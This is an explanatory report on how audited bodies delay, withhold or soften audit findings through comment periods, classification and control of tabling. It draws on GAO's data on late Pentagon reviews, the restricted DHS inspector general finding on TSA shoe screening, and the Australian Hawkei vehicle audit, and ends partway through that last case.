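# How audited parties' control over the timing and clearance of audit reports affects their findings

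## How an audit report reaches the public, and where the audited party has a say

Independent auditors examine governments, public agencies and some companies on behalf of people who cannot inspect those bodies themselves. They report on how an agency spent its money, whether a programme worked, or whether a safety claim is justified. Before a report is published, the audited party usually reads a draft and comments on it. Some arrangements also let it remove secrets, choose the release date, or refuse release altogether. There are good reasons for these powers, but they also let the audited party influence findings about its own conduct.

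Supreme audit institutions are the national audit offices that check a government's spending and performance. The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index* (2021) sorts them into three broad models. In Britain, Canada and India, an office of professional auditors reports to parliament. In France, Italy and much of Latin America and francophone Africa, the audit office is a court that rules on whether officials obeyed the law, and it typically has limited contact with parliament. Japan, Indonesia and South Korea have a board whose members decide together. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress created in 1921, audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf.

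Inspectors general sit within US government departments and report to both the department's head and Congress, so the person who runs the department is among the first to read a damaging report. Legislative committees also hold inquiries, and they often need the government's agreement to publish what they found in classified files. The newest overseers are external evaluators of artificial intelligence, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They examine a developer's models or safety claims, usually with the developer's permission.

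### From evidence to publication

Under GAO's (2019) published protocols for working with federal agencies, for example, an audit begins with a letter that sets out the subject and the questions. GAO expects an opening meeting within 14 days of asking for one. Its staff then gather evidence from records and interviews, and GAO can go to court to enforce its access. An audited party can still answer slowly or send incomplete files. If the auditors never obtain the documents that would support a finding, it does not reach the draft.

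When the fieldwork ends, GAO holds a closing meeting with the agency. Officials who learn the likely findings there can start to dispute them before they see any of the report.

The draft then goes to the agency for comments. GAO generally allows 7 to 30 days and asks for a single agency position, with reasons for any disagreement. If a senior official prefers to comment orally, GAO writes a summary and gives it to the official to check. At this step, the audited party can correct a wrong figure, supply a document the auditors missed, dispute a conclusion, or let the deadline pass.

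Clearance, the check that decides which parts of a report may be published, runs over the same period. GAO (2024) distinguishes security reviews, which look for classified information such as material marked Secret or Top Secret, from sensitivity reviews, which look for information that is restricted but not classified. The agency does the checking and returns its markings in writing. These markings can require the auditor to cut passages from the public version (a redaction) or to restrict the whole report to authorised readers.

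Formally, the auditors then decide the final text, weighing the comments and correcting any errors they have revealed. In practice, the audited party can use this time to press for softer wording or a shorter conclusion, and auditors who will need the same officials' cooperation next year have some reason to listen.

Delivering an audit report and publishing it are separate steps, even when both happen on the same day. Members of Congress who asked for a GAO report have a limited opportunity to delay its public release while they prepare a briefing, according to the OECD chapter *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions*. In many parliamentary systems, somebody must first present the report to the legislature, or "table" it. If that person is a minister, the audited government controls when that happens. By publication day, the audited party has often known the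 findings for weeks and can have its rebuttal ready.

### Delay, withholding and softening

A report is delayed if it is published later than the auditor would have chosen. Suppose auditors finish a draft in March showing that a new ambulance dispatch system loses one call in fifty. The health ministry returns its comments in November, two months after renewing the supplier's contract. The auditors then publish the draft unchanged, but too late to inform the renewal decision.

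Withholding keeps all or part of a finding from the public or from those who need it. For example, a dam safety audit might list nine dams that failed inspection. If the water agency marks the list as sensitive, the names are blacked out in the public version, and families living below those dams learn only that a list exists.

Softening a finding means making it weaker than the evidence supports, under pressure or in anticipation of it. In an invented example, a draft reads "the ministry did not test the fire alarms". After a tense meeting, and with no new evidence, the published sentence becomes "the ministry could strengthen its approach to alarm testing". If the ministry had produced records of the tests, dropping the original charge would have been a correction. Someone who sees only the published sentence cannot tell whether the finding was softened or corrected. Softening may leave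 no trace, whereas a late report carries a date and a redaction usually leaves a visible gap.

### Where the control comes from

The right to comment on a draft report is the mildest form of control. Auditors make mistakes, and a report can end an official's career, so accuracy and fairness both call for hearing the people criticised before the text is final. This is a legal duty in some countries and only good practice in others, according to *Principles of SAI Independence*, a commentary from the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports supreme audit institutions (SAIs) around the world. The auditor still decides what the report says, but the audited party gains time and a chance to persuade. The time is most open to abuse, and IDI warns that an audited body can slow a report by taking very long over its feedback. IDI recommends that the head of the audit office set a deadline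 that allows a thorough reply but comes while the findings still matter.

The power to classify is stronger, because an auditor who publishes a classified passage may be committing a crime. Classification can prevent real harm, since a report that describes an unrepaired flaw in a military network can help an attacker. But the officials best placed to judge the danger often work for the agency that the finding embarrasses, and outsiders have little to test their judgement against. Their decision can also affect what is published outside the report, since GAO's public database of its recommendations leaves out those that the audited agency deems classified or sensitive.

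The power to lay a report before a legislature has a different justification. The legislature is normally the auditor's main client, and its members have a fair claim to hear the findings before the newspapers do. That claim justifies giving them the report first, but does not by itself justify delaying it. Officials and others in several countries told the OECD that some finished reports are slow to reach the legislature because no rule makes tabling automatic, which leaves room for political calculation even where nobody intended it. Canada has removed most of that room by giving the government no say in the date. The Auditor General sends each report to the Speaker of the House of Commons, who must table it at once or, if the House is not in session, within 15 sitting days.

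The remaining source of control, and the most important one for AI evaluators, is a contract that requires the audited party's consent to publication. These evaluators generally work under agreements with the developers they examine. A private company may have no legal duty to admit an outside examiner, and if it fears for its trade secrets or security it can refuse, which means there is no report. The auditor therefore accepts a consent clause in exchange for access, and how much it gives up depends on the wording. A clause that lets the company strike out only confidential technical details works much like a security review. If the company can refuse publication for any reason, it can also suppress unwelcome conclusions. An auditor who wants to resist has only the contract to rely on, not a statute, and risks losing future access.

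### The Lima and Mexico Declarations

National audit offices have an agreed international standard for reporting their findings and considering audited bodies' comments. Their worldwide association, the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), adopted the first part in 1977, and the current edition is *The Lima Declaration* (2019). It requires an audit office to report its findings to parliament independently every year and the report to be public. Audited bodies must comment within a period set by law or by the audit office, and the auditors must give their views "due consideration" but need not agree with them.

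Under the declaration, when disclosing a secret would harm an interest that the law protects, or one otherwise "worthy of protection", the audit office itself weighs that harm against the benefits of disclosure. Many governments do not follow this position. In the American procedure described above, the audited agency marks the sensitive material.

Thirty years later the association turned the general precepts into eight principles, now in force as INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019). Principle 5 gives audit offices the right and the obligation to report on their work. Under Principle 6 they decide the content of their reports, taking the audited body's views into account "as appropriate". They also decide the timing, unless the law prescribes specific reporting requirements. They may publish the reports only once these "have been formally tabled or delivered to the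 appropriate authority".

That last condition can prevent an audit office from publishing even when it fully controls its text and timetable, because someone else has not yet tabled the report. IDI calls the condition contentious and says that in practice it can mean audit reports rarely reach the public, because of technicalities or delays in presenting them. It describes good practice as publishing reports when they are delivered to the legislature or soon after. The law forbids some audit offices to report publicly under any circumstances.

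In the preamble to the Mexico Declaration, INTOSAI concedes that no audit office meets all of the declaration's detailed provisions. The United Nations General Assembly has encouraged states to apply both declarations, but "in a manner consistent with their national institutional structures", which leaves governments a lot of discretion. Both declarations address only supreme audit institutions. Other oversight bodies told the OECD that many of them have no comparable global framework to appeal to.

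### How many audit offices can publish freely

The most recent worldwide figures come from IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023), which draws on a survey of 166 audit offices. Of these, 66 per cent said they had full freedom to publish their reports, and the same share said they had full freedom over content and timing. Another 14 per cent had no freedom to publish, and an equal share published nothing. While 75 per cent were fully free to submit their reports, the step before publication, 16 per cent described severe obstruction. On average the offices published 69 per cent of their audit reports, down from 77 per cent in the 2020 edition. IDI planned to begin the next survey in 2026, according to its *Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026* (2025).

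The decline looks steeper over the longer term, but its size is less certain than its direction. In IDI's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2017* (2017), 82 per cent of 170 offices said they were fully free from interference by the legislature or the executive in deciding the content and timing of their reports. Six years later the share was 66 per cent, but the set of respondents had changed and the wording of the questions may have too. IDI's own score for the freedom to publish fell by only two points between 2020 and 2023.

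The World Bank measured something similar from outside the audit offices. Between 2019 and 2021 its staff scored 118 countries on ten indicators. One indicator covers whether the audit office reports to the legislature at least annually, determines the content, form and timing of that report, and makes its reports public. Seventy-eight countries, again about two thirds, earned full marks, 33 earned half and 7 earned nothing, for an average of 0.80 out of 1. The assessors noted undue delays in finalising and publishing reports. The bank scored only its borrowers, so Britain, Sweden, Australia and the United States are absent, and it did not discuss the scores with the audit offices. The rough figure is somewhat more trustworthy because two very different methods produced nearly the same share.

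The World Bank's indicator probably overstates auditors' freedom over their reports. It makes an exception for content, form and timing "laid down in law", so a country can score well even if its law lets the government choose the release date. All eight South Asian countries received full marks, including India, where the government lays the national auditor's reports before parliament.

Softening is even harder to detect in a survey, because an office that trims its findings in advance may sincerely report that nobody interfered. Pressure can also come through the budget, without anyone touching the report's text. In the 2023 survey, 44 per cent of audit offices reported that the executive had interfered in their budgets, including through cuts and late payments. An auditor that depends on the audited government for funds has a motive for caution, whatever the rules on publication. The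 OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* asked 50 audit offices what undermined their independence. Informal factors, meaning unwritten norms, expectations and behaviour, made up 43 per cent of the answers, and the rest concerned the law.

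## The Pentagon's late reviews of draft audit reports

GAO has measured the kind of slow feedback from audited bodies that IDI warned about. It tracked how many days the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) took to return each draft between December 2022 and November 2024. The department sent about half of its comments late throughout this period. By the end, it was also late with nearly nine in ten of its checks for sensitive information.

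### What GAO needs back from the department

The Pentagon almost always gets the full 30 days to comment, the usual maximum at GAO since the early 2000s. Both federal law and GAO policy set this limit. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may allow longer only if the agency shows that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. The department also generally sees the draft's findings several weeks or months before the 30 days begin, in a statement of facts that GAO hands over at the closing meeting.

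The department has to do any security or sensitivity review because GAO has neither original classification authority (the power to declare information secret) nor derivative authority (the power to carry existing secrecy markings into a new document). The department's rules require its reviewers to give reasons for withholding a passage.

Clearance therefore gives the department more control over the publication date than comments do. If comments do not arrive, GAO can publish without them, and the department loses its chance to reply in print, so a long wait for comments is partly GAO's choice. GAO calls publishing without comments an unusual step. It did so once in the first six months of the count, after the department had missed three successive extensions, and three times in the last six months. The department commented on 285 drafts over the two years. GAO cannot publish without a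 security review, because nobody there has the authority to decide that a passage is safe to print.

### Two years of counted days

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023 required GAO to track how long the Pentagon took to review its draft reports, after concerns that the reports were coming too late to inform debate. GAO published four studies, each covering about six months. Its staff recorded when they sent each draft and when the Pentagon replied, then compared their data with the Pentagon's own. They treated a reply as late if it took more than 30 calendar days.

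| Period | Agency comments | Sensitivity reviews | Security reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to May 2023 | 34 days on average; 21 of 42 late | 34 days; 10 of 17 late | 31 days; 2 of 6 late |
| May to Nov 2023 | 35 days; 42 of 76 late | 40 days; 17 of 26 late | 77 days; 2 of 2 late |
| Nov 2023 to May 2024 | 36 days; 43 of 85 late | 41 days; 17 of 26 late | 44 days; 5 of 10 late |
| May to Nov 2024 | 42 days; 45 of 82 late | 54 days; 29 of 33 late | 74 days; 4 of 6 late |

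In the final period, GAO received 55 per cent of comments, 88 per cent of sensitivity reviews and 67 per cent of security reviews after the deadline. The slowest reply, on a draft about replacing strategic aircraft, took 182 days. The reply to a draft assessment of missile defence for fiscal year 2023 took 161 days.

Between the first period and the last, the average time rose by 23 per cent for comments, 58 per cent for sensitivity reviews and 138 per cent for security reviews. The increase for security reviews is the least reliable, because each period had only six of them. One in the final period took 182 days. Without it, the other five average about 52 days, and the increase falls to roughly 70 per cent.

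The figures for comments are based on many more drafts, and the problem there was mainly the longest delays. The median response time was 31 days in each of the first three periods and 33 in the fourth, and the share of late comments stayed between 50 and 55 per cent. But late comments missed the deadline by an average of 16 days in the first two periods, 19 in the third and 29 in the fourth, and the longest wait grew from 71 days to 128, then 145, then 182. A congressional committee can't plan around an unpredictable five-month delay the way it can around a routine one of a week or two.

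Extensions did little to reduce the delays. In the final period, GAO granted extensions for 38 of the 45 late sets of comments. The department met the new deadline for 13 and missed it for 25, by an average of 16 days. (GAO's web summary wrongly gives 13 as the number missed.) The department met 53 per cent of its extended deadlines for comments in the first period, 71 per cent in the second and only 34 per cent in the last. For one draft, it asked for six extensions and missed every new deadline. The legal ground for allowing more time is greater accuracy, but GAO did not publish its reasons for individual extensions, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applied that test.

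These figures measure only lateness. GAO did not record what changes the department requested, how many passages the reviewers marked for removal, or whether any conclusion was weakened. The dates also don't establish whether the department was reluctant to respond. Comments took 145 days on a draft about civilian harm, but they also took 59 days on one about single-use plastics. Testing for reluctance would require comparing critical drafts with favourable ones, and GAO did not rate its drafts that way. It also studied only one department, so there is no baseline from other agencies. GAO says late replies delayed its reports, but it did not calculate how many days each reply added.

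### The dispute over causes

The department accepted the first study's conclusions and partly accepted those of the next three. In a January 2025 letter that GAO reprinted, the department blamed the delays on the time that secrecy reviews take, changes in which office was responsible, the need to coordinate many parts of the department, and review by senior leaders, which it called "by far the factor with the most impact on timeliness". In its 2023 letter, which Kiowa County Press quoted, it had also mentioned day-to-day staffing demands.

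All of this could happen without bad faith, but the emphasis on senior leaders matters because they are more likely to care how the department comes across than specialists, who can correct a figure or spot a secret. The dates are consistent with the department's account. In the final period, 15 of the 33 late secrecy reviews, including the three slowest, took exactly as many days as the comments on the same draft. The department may often have held both until one senior person signed off, though GAO did not investigate this.

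The department also blamed GAO's drafts for the delays. Each portion of a classified document is normally marked with its level of secrecy. GAO's drafts had only one provisional level for the whole document, which the department said slowed its reviewers. It asked for 45 days to review all drafts, and later for 60 days to review those without portion markings. In response to the third study, it said it had been late only on drafts without these markings.

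GAO replied that 21 of the 43 late sets of comments in that period were on drafts that needed no secrecy review. It had also pointed out in its first study that for nearly five years it had sent a list of the classified sources with every classified draft. It had also offered to go through the material with officials, who sometimes declined.

This refutes the claim that only unmarked drafts were late, but not the broader claim that secrecy reviews cause delays. In the final period, drafts that also needed a secrecy review made up fewer than half of the total (39 of 86) but accounted for at least 33 of the 45 late sets of comments.

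In August 2024 GAO conceded on the markings and issued guidance requiring its teams to put tentative markings on each portion of a classified draft and attach the list of sources. The department's reviewers still make the final decision, and GAO had earlier said it would still need a "thorough and unbiased evaluation by the audited agency's experts". GAO therefore relies on the audited party to judge impartially what the public may read.

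The department says that it met the 30-day deadline whenever GAO had marked the draft. GAO replied that it had not tracked this. GAO's figures cannot show whether the claim is true, because the guidance came halfway through the final period, which included only six security reviews. Marking classified drafts would also do little to speed up comments on unclassified reports.

GAO discusses its draft recommendations at the closing meeting, but it refused a further request from the department to provide them in writing at that point. It explained that it had not settled the recommendations by then and that comments at and after the meeting helped to shape them. Early written versions might have prevented misunderstandings, as the department argued, but they would also have given the department more time to contest particular wording.

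Publicly tracking delays had seemed to reduce them in an earlier case. In 2020 GAO began tracking how promptly the department arranged opening meetings for audits, and the share of late meetings fell from 29 to 11 per cent over four periods. But average review times for draft reports kept rising, even after the department launched a dashboard in January 2024 to help its leaders follow GAO's audits. This is probably because officials have to agree on the department's position before they comment on a draft, but not before they schedule a meeting.

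### Records that took 10 to 23 months

In some audits, the department caused a much longer delay before clearance began by holding back records that GAO needed to write the draft. Congress directed the DoD Inspector General to examine how the department handles GAO's requests, which led to the *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025).

GAO told the inspector general's auditors that the department generally answered ordinary requests on time. From its 741 audits of the department between October 2021 and August 2024, GAO cited five as examples of audits in which it had struggled to get information, though one of them predated that period. Because these were only examples, they do not show how often such problems occurred. The inspector general examined three of the five, all involving highly sensitive records, and found that the department had taken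 between 10 and 23 months after the opening meeting to provide everything GAO requested.

The longest case was an audit of nuclear weapons capabilities. GAO waited 4 months for the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, 10 months for a plan to implement it, and 18 months for the guidance on nuclear employment. It received the last of the material after 23 months. Officials spent five months getting the request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, whose office controls such releases. During that time, the office made the responsible official change the request's format several times.

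In an audit of the department's policies on the law of war, the official in charge did not start the internal request for five months. A successor needed another month to work out how to start it. The policy office then took six months to decide on access, although the department's rules allow 21 days. In the third case, on new Army and Marine Corps units, the policy office turned down the first request without any formal process. The official handling it did not know how to make a formal request, and working that out took 5 of the 10 months.

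The DoD Inspector General attributed these delays to unclear procedures and poor training. Of the five officials who handled the three audits, none had received all the available guidance and one had received none. Confusion could credibly explain much of the lost time, but not the six months in the office that had the authority to decide. GAO could also have pushed harder. When an agency does not produce records within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General may write to its head, who then has 20 days to respond. GAO did not use this power in any of the three cases and kept working through the assigned officials.

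All three audits also appear in GAO's lists of late replies. The department took 54 to 80 days to comment on the drafts and 41 to 79 days to complete the security reviews. These replies were late, but they took far less time than the wait for records. GAO had waited 23 months for documents in the nuclear audit, but its figures count that audit as a reply 24 days late and within its extended deadline.

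Slow clearance delays conclusions that auditors have already reached, whereas slow access to records can weaken their evidence or keep them from reaching a conclusion at all. While GAO waited for records on the nuclear audit, it received other useful material and kept working. But the inspector general concluded that the delays had prevented timely reports.

The inspector general recommended that the policy office set out the steps and approvals required for such a request. The Under Secretary for Policy did not respond to the draft, so the inspector general published the report in August 2025 without a response, listed the recommendation as unresolved and asked for an answer within 30 days. The Director of Administration and Management agreed to create a certification programme for the people who handle GAO's requests, and was also setting up shared email addresses so that both sides could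 see when a request had stalled.

### GAO's access since February 2025

In February 2025, GAO published the last of the four studies of late replies that Congress had asked for. More recent accounts of GAO's difficulties mostly concern access to information at other departments. At a staff meeting in May 2026, GAO's leaders described "significant access issues", according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). They named the White House Office of Management and Budget, the Small Business Administration and the departments of housing, commerce and education as especially uncooperative, but did not name the Pentagon.

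The Pentagon had, however, offered little help with a GAO audit that ran from July 2024 to May 2025. The audit examined whether a senator's 11-month block on senior military promotions had harmed combat readiness. None of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders would speak to the auditors, NOTUS reported, and GAO relied partly on the department's public statements to conclude that readiness had not suffered. That conclusion may be correct, but the auditors reached it without interviewing the people best placed to confirm or contradict it.

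The budget office's resistance could affect audits across the government. GAO had coordinated with that office on the protocols for its dealings with agencies, including the time allowed for comments. In March 2026 the office questioned GAO's authority in new guidance on agencies' internal controls, according to Nextgov's *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance* (2026).

GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that GAO still gets what it needs and publishes for most of its work, but doesn't track how many audits run into access problems. At the May meeting, GAO leaders told staff to record missed deadlines so that supervisors or members of Congress could step in. They also advised staff to consider accommodating reluctant agencies, for example by narrowing their requests. Auditors who request less may find less, even if the agency never reviews the draft.

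## The restricted report on US airport screening, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon delayed GAO's reports by returning drafts late. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished a critical audit of airport checkpoints in November 2025 without waiting for comments, but the department had already restricted a key finding to 13 people. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, none of them led the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens passengers and would have to fix the problem.

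### From the shoes policy to the restricted finding

In December 2001 a man tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami, and from 2006 passengers at US airports had to take their shoes off at checkpoints. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended that requirement on 8 July 2025. According to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026), the department promised shorter waits and argued that better technology and several layers of security would maintain standards. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* cited a source briefed on the decision who said the department had not directly consulted TSA before the announcement.

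Undercover testers working for Joseph Cuffari, the department's inspector general, then tried to get simulated weapons or explosives through checkpoints, a method known as red team testing. They found that TSA's body scanners could not screen shoes effectively, but it is unclear how many scanners had this weakness. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that most did, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*. Senator Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, also relied on the Journal but referred only to "certain" scanners.

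On 26 August, seven weeks after the policy began, Cuffari sent a seven-day letter, a rare form of urgent warning, to Noem, the department head who had announced the policy. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general must immediately report a particularly serious problem to the head of the department, who then has seven days to send the report to Congress with any comments.

On 18 September the department issued a memo limiting who could see the finding, whose classification it had raised to Top Secret. Noem's list allowed access for three members of Congress, seven DHS employees, two people in Cuffari's office and one in the Executive Office of the President. Anyone else needed her written permission.

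The department sent no technical comments on the draft, and Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November. He kept control of its text and date, but a limit on distribution can still keep unaltered findings from the people who could use them.

### How the restriction held up the response

An agency normally answers an inspector general's report with a management decision, which states whether it agrees with each recommendation and what it will do in response. The auditors can then check whether the agency has done what it said it would. TSA's decision was due by 30 January 2026, 90 days after the final report.

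In February, Cuffari told TSA's leaders that the decision was overdue and that the memo had prevented his office from discussing the audit's substance with them since September. He asked Noem to withdraw the limit on distribution so that his auditors could work with the agency responsible for the fix. CBS News reported that she did not, and that letters in December, February and March asking for a formal response went unanswered. The recommendations stayed "open and unresolved", the official term for recommendations on which the agency has not stated its position.

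The restriction does not fully explain this silence. Noem and the seven DHS employees on her list could read the finding, so someone at the department could have replied. The acting head of TSA, Ha Nguyen McNeill, had also testified under oath that she read the final report in November and agreed with its findings and recommendations. Sen. Tammy Duckworth reminded her of this in a letter of 3 April 2026, which Duckworth's office published in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*.

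McNeill's testimony is hard to reconcile with the account that the finding was withheld from TSA's leaders. Noem may have given McNeill permission to see it, or the report McNeill read may have left it out. But even if McNeill had read the full report, she would have needed technical staff and checkpoint managers to plan a fix, and the auditors could not discuss the finding with them.

TSA had also been slow to deal with covert test results when no similar restriction was known to be in place. At a 2019 U.S. House hearing, a speaker cited GAO's finding that covert tests had identified nine vulnerabilities since 2015 and that none had been formally resolved by September 2018. Some delay was therefore likely in 2026 even without the restriction, but the restriction made it worse by blocking the discussions that come before any formal decision.

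The restrictions also applied to most of Congress. Cuffari wrote that he could not discuss the substance of the audit with lawmakers outside the approved group. Instead, the department's own lawyers briefed members of Congress on the finding against it, and those members could not question the people who had run the tests. A former official who had overseen earlier covert tests told CBS News that using the department's lawyers for the briefings was "completely inappropriate".

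At a Senate hearing in early March, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley said his office had heard that GAO had been unable to obtain the report or speak to TSA staff for its own review, though he acknowledged that this might not be accurate. If it was, GAO could not examine the evidence, which is a more basic obstacle than its usual dependence on agencies to clear its drafts.

GAO had been able to make much more public a few years earlier. In January 2019 it completed a classified report on TSA's covert testing, and it later issued a public version that left out the test results and other details TSA considered classified or sensitive. The public version still reported that TSA was not resolving the vulnerabilities it found, without revealing how to exploit them.

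### The secretary's testimony

Noem told lawmakers under oath that "all of the recommendations" in the report had already been implemented. On 4 March 2026 Cuffari wrote to McNeill that he had asked both her and Noem for information to support this, but neither the department nor TSA had given him any, in writing or orally. He requested original documents describing what they had done about each recommendation.

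The two statements can both be true, since the department might have made changes and failed to tell its inspector general. But the recommendations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what carrying them out would have involved or whether the shoes policy could have stayed in place. Congress would ordinarily look to the inspector general to confirm a claim like Noem's, but he had no information that would let him do so.

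Much of the public account rests on unnamed sources and on letters from Cuffari, whose reputation is damaged. In 2024 a panel of inspectors general and other federal investigators found that he had abused his authority and engaged in substantial misconduct, according to Government Executive's *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges* (2026). Most of the findings concerned an outside investigation he had commissioned into former employees who had questioned his qualifications. They are a reason to be careful with his judgements, such as his charge that the department "systematically obstructed" his work. They matter less for his statement that no reply had arrived, because the department could have refuted it by producing the reply.

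The department denied that Noem had ignored the findings. A spokesperson told CBS News that it was confident in its layers of security and that TSA had run more than 1,000 red team tests of its own in the past year. If so, TSA takes covert testing seriously, but without the results, readers cannot tell whether it had closed the gap that Cuffari's testers found.

### How far the security case reaches

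There is a strong case for keeping the details from the public. Anyone can see that passengers keep their shoes on, but knowing which scanners miss which objects would greatly help an attacker until TSA fixes the weakness. Duckworth's letter quoted the department's own assessment that the war with Iran was creating a "heightened threat environment", which made it more important both to keep the details secret and to fix the weakness quickly.

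The department could also point to past leaks. In 2015 somebody leaked the results of covert tests at 15 airports, where screeners had missed mock weapons or explosives in the vast majority of attempts. Defense Daily reported in 2009 on an earlier breach, in which a TSA email described covert testers and their methods to staff. A TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that it had compromised the tests.

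These incidents justify a short list of readers within TSA, but not the exclusion of TSA's leaders, who run the checkpoints and could have named a few cleared specialists to work on the problem. Noem could have ordered one remedy without telling TSA why: making passengers take off their shoes again. That might have hinted at the weakness, but it would also have made knowing about it much less useful to an attacker. It would also have greatly strengthened the case for keeping TSA out while the department looked for a permanent fix.

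Earlier inspectors general had protected test results while still sharing them with the agency. In 2015 John Roth, then inspector general, gave a report classified Secret to both the department and a House committee (Roth, 2015). Peter Neffenger, then head of TSA, met him several times to understand the failures and told senators that finding and fixing their causes was his highest priority. The department retrained TSA officers on a large scale and overhauled its screening procedures. Secrecy did not prevent this response, but good procedure alone cannot explain it, because the leak had put the department under heavy public pressure.

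TSA had responded through normal channels in other cases. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG, 2019) testified that TSA agreed with all five of its recommendations after covert tests of checked baggage screening and had completed work on four by 2019. In an unclassified summary of another round of baggage tests, the office reported weaknesses in staff performance, procedures and equipment. HSToday reported that TSA accepted all three recommendations from that round, whose content stayed secret.

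A similar summary in 2025 could have told the public, without mentioning shoes, that checkpoint tests had revealed a serious weakness and that the department had yet to respond. It would still have embarrassed the secretary, and sources told the Wall Street Journal that her office raised the classification to keep the findings from becoming public. Raising it could protect both passengers and her policy, so this does not prove that she meant to protect the policy, but it shows why the official who announced a policy should not be the only person deciding who may read a test of it.

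### What the law lets the secretary restrict

American inspectors general generally decide for themselves what to audit, but the law gives the Homeland Security secretary unusual power over the department's inspector general. The U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Department of Homeland Security* (section 417) puts the inspector general under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in audits and investigations that need certain sensitive information. This information includes intelligence and counterterrorism matters, undercover operations, ongoing criminal investigations, and anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

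The secretary can also stop such an audit or deny the inspector general access to the information, but only if she determines that doing so is necessary to prevent disclosure, preserve national security or avoid significant harm to the country's interests. The last of these grounds could cover a wide range of cases.

As a safeguard, a secretary who uses any of these powers must notify the inspector general in writing within seven days and give reasons. The inspector general then has 30 days to send Congress a copy and state whether he agrees. Congress keeps its right to any information it seeks, and under a separate provision, nothing in the inspectors general law authorises withholding information from it.

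Cuffari described this procedure in a letter to Congress on 2 March 2026. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, attached it to a letter of protest to the department's general counsel. Cuffari wrote that no Homeland Security secretary had ever sent him a notice invoking the power, which leaves the legal basis for the September memo in doubt. If Noem was directing an audit under section 417, she was required to send him a notice with reasons, and Congress should have received a copy. If she was relying only on the government's general rules for classified information, section 417 required no notice, and she could restrict a finished finding without giving the explanation required for stopping the audit.

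The department did remind Cuffari's office that section 417 existed. In February, Duckworth accused its general counsel, James Percival, of sending unprompted emails about the power as an implied threat, and of demanding a list of every open audit and investigation. Percival replied that neither he nor Noem had tried to halt anything, and that he wanted the list so she could judge whether using the power might ever be appropriate (The Hill, 2026). A department spokesperson added that Congress had passed the law and could change it. This is a fair defence of the power itself, but an inspector general who must give a list of his investigations to the official who can stop them has reason to choose his next subject carefully, even if she never stops one.

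Cuffari's letter was mainly about a separate dispute over access to records. Its appendix listed 11 cases in which the department had refused or withdrawn access. TSA, for example, gave his auditors extracts from Secure Flight, which checks passengers against watchlists, but not direct access to the system, so they could not verify the data. Percival wanted more justification before granting such requests. Cuffari reported the access problems to Congress even though Percival had warned him that doing so could border on "a material misrepresentation".

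The deadline for TSA's response gave the inspector general less leverage than claims that the law was violated suggest. Duckworth based the 90-day limit on federal law, guidance from the White House budget office and the department's own directives. A note in the U.S. Code gives agencies 12 months from an inspector general's report to finish acting on its recommendations. If they miss that date, the inspector general must list the matter in his half-yearly reports until they finish. He cannot force them to act, and those reports also go to Congress through the department's head.

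### Under the new secretary

President Trump announced Noem's dismissal on 5 March 2026, and Markwayne Mullin was sworn in as her successor later that month. Mullin had not written the memo or announced the shoes policy, so he could have lifted the restriction with little harm to himself. But WTOP reported that when Duckworth wrote to McNeill on 3 April, passengers were still keeping their shoes on and the department had not sent its formal response. Duckworth called for TSA to require shoe removal again until it had fixed the weakness and the inspector general had tested the fix.

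There appears to be no public account of what Mullin then did about the restriction or whether TSA submitted its decision. The 12-month deadline for completing action on the report passed on 1 November 2026. Because the finding is classified, TSA could have repaired the scanners by then without the public knowing.

Cuffari's office has continued to publish critical audits of TSA on less sensitive subjects. In autumn 2026 it reported that the agency had been slow to disable departing employees' computer accounts. TSA agreed with all five recommendations and had already introduced a new process in July (ExecutiveGov, *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit*, 2026). Another audit found that TSA had failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports (Newhouse, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, 2026). Some workers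 had kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices.

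## The Australian vehicle audit that lost its conclusion

In the airport case, the head of the audited department decided who could read the finding. In Australia in 2018, the pressure came from Thales Australia, a private company that had sold armoured vehicles to the government. Thales objected to parts of a national audit of the purchase, and the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, ordered the auditors to leave out information, including part of the overall conclusion. The Auditor-General, Grant Hehir, then announced that he could not say whether the purchase had been good value.

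### The purchase

The Hawkei is a light army vehicle that protects its crew from bullets and explosions. In October 2015 the Department of Defence agreed to buy 1,100 of them from Thales, along with 1,058 trailers. In its report on the purchase, *Army's Protected Mobility Vehicle — Light*, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) put the total cost of the project at A$2.2 billion.

Defence first planned to buy the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), which the United States was developing, and spent A$43 million as a partner in the programme. After what the auditors called "extensive industry lobbying", Defence sought money in 2009 for Australian designs that it had earlier judged risky and expensive. In December 2011 Defence made the Hawkei its first choice and the JLTV its fallback. It also left the American programme, which looked likely to be cancelled. Within days the United States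 decided to continue the programme, but Defence did not reconsider.

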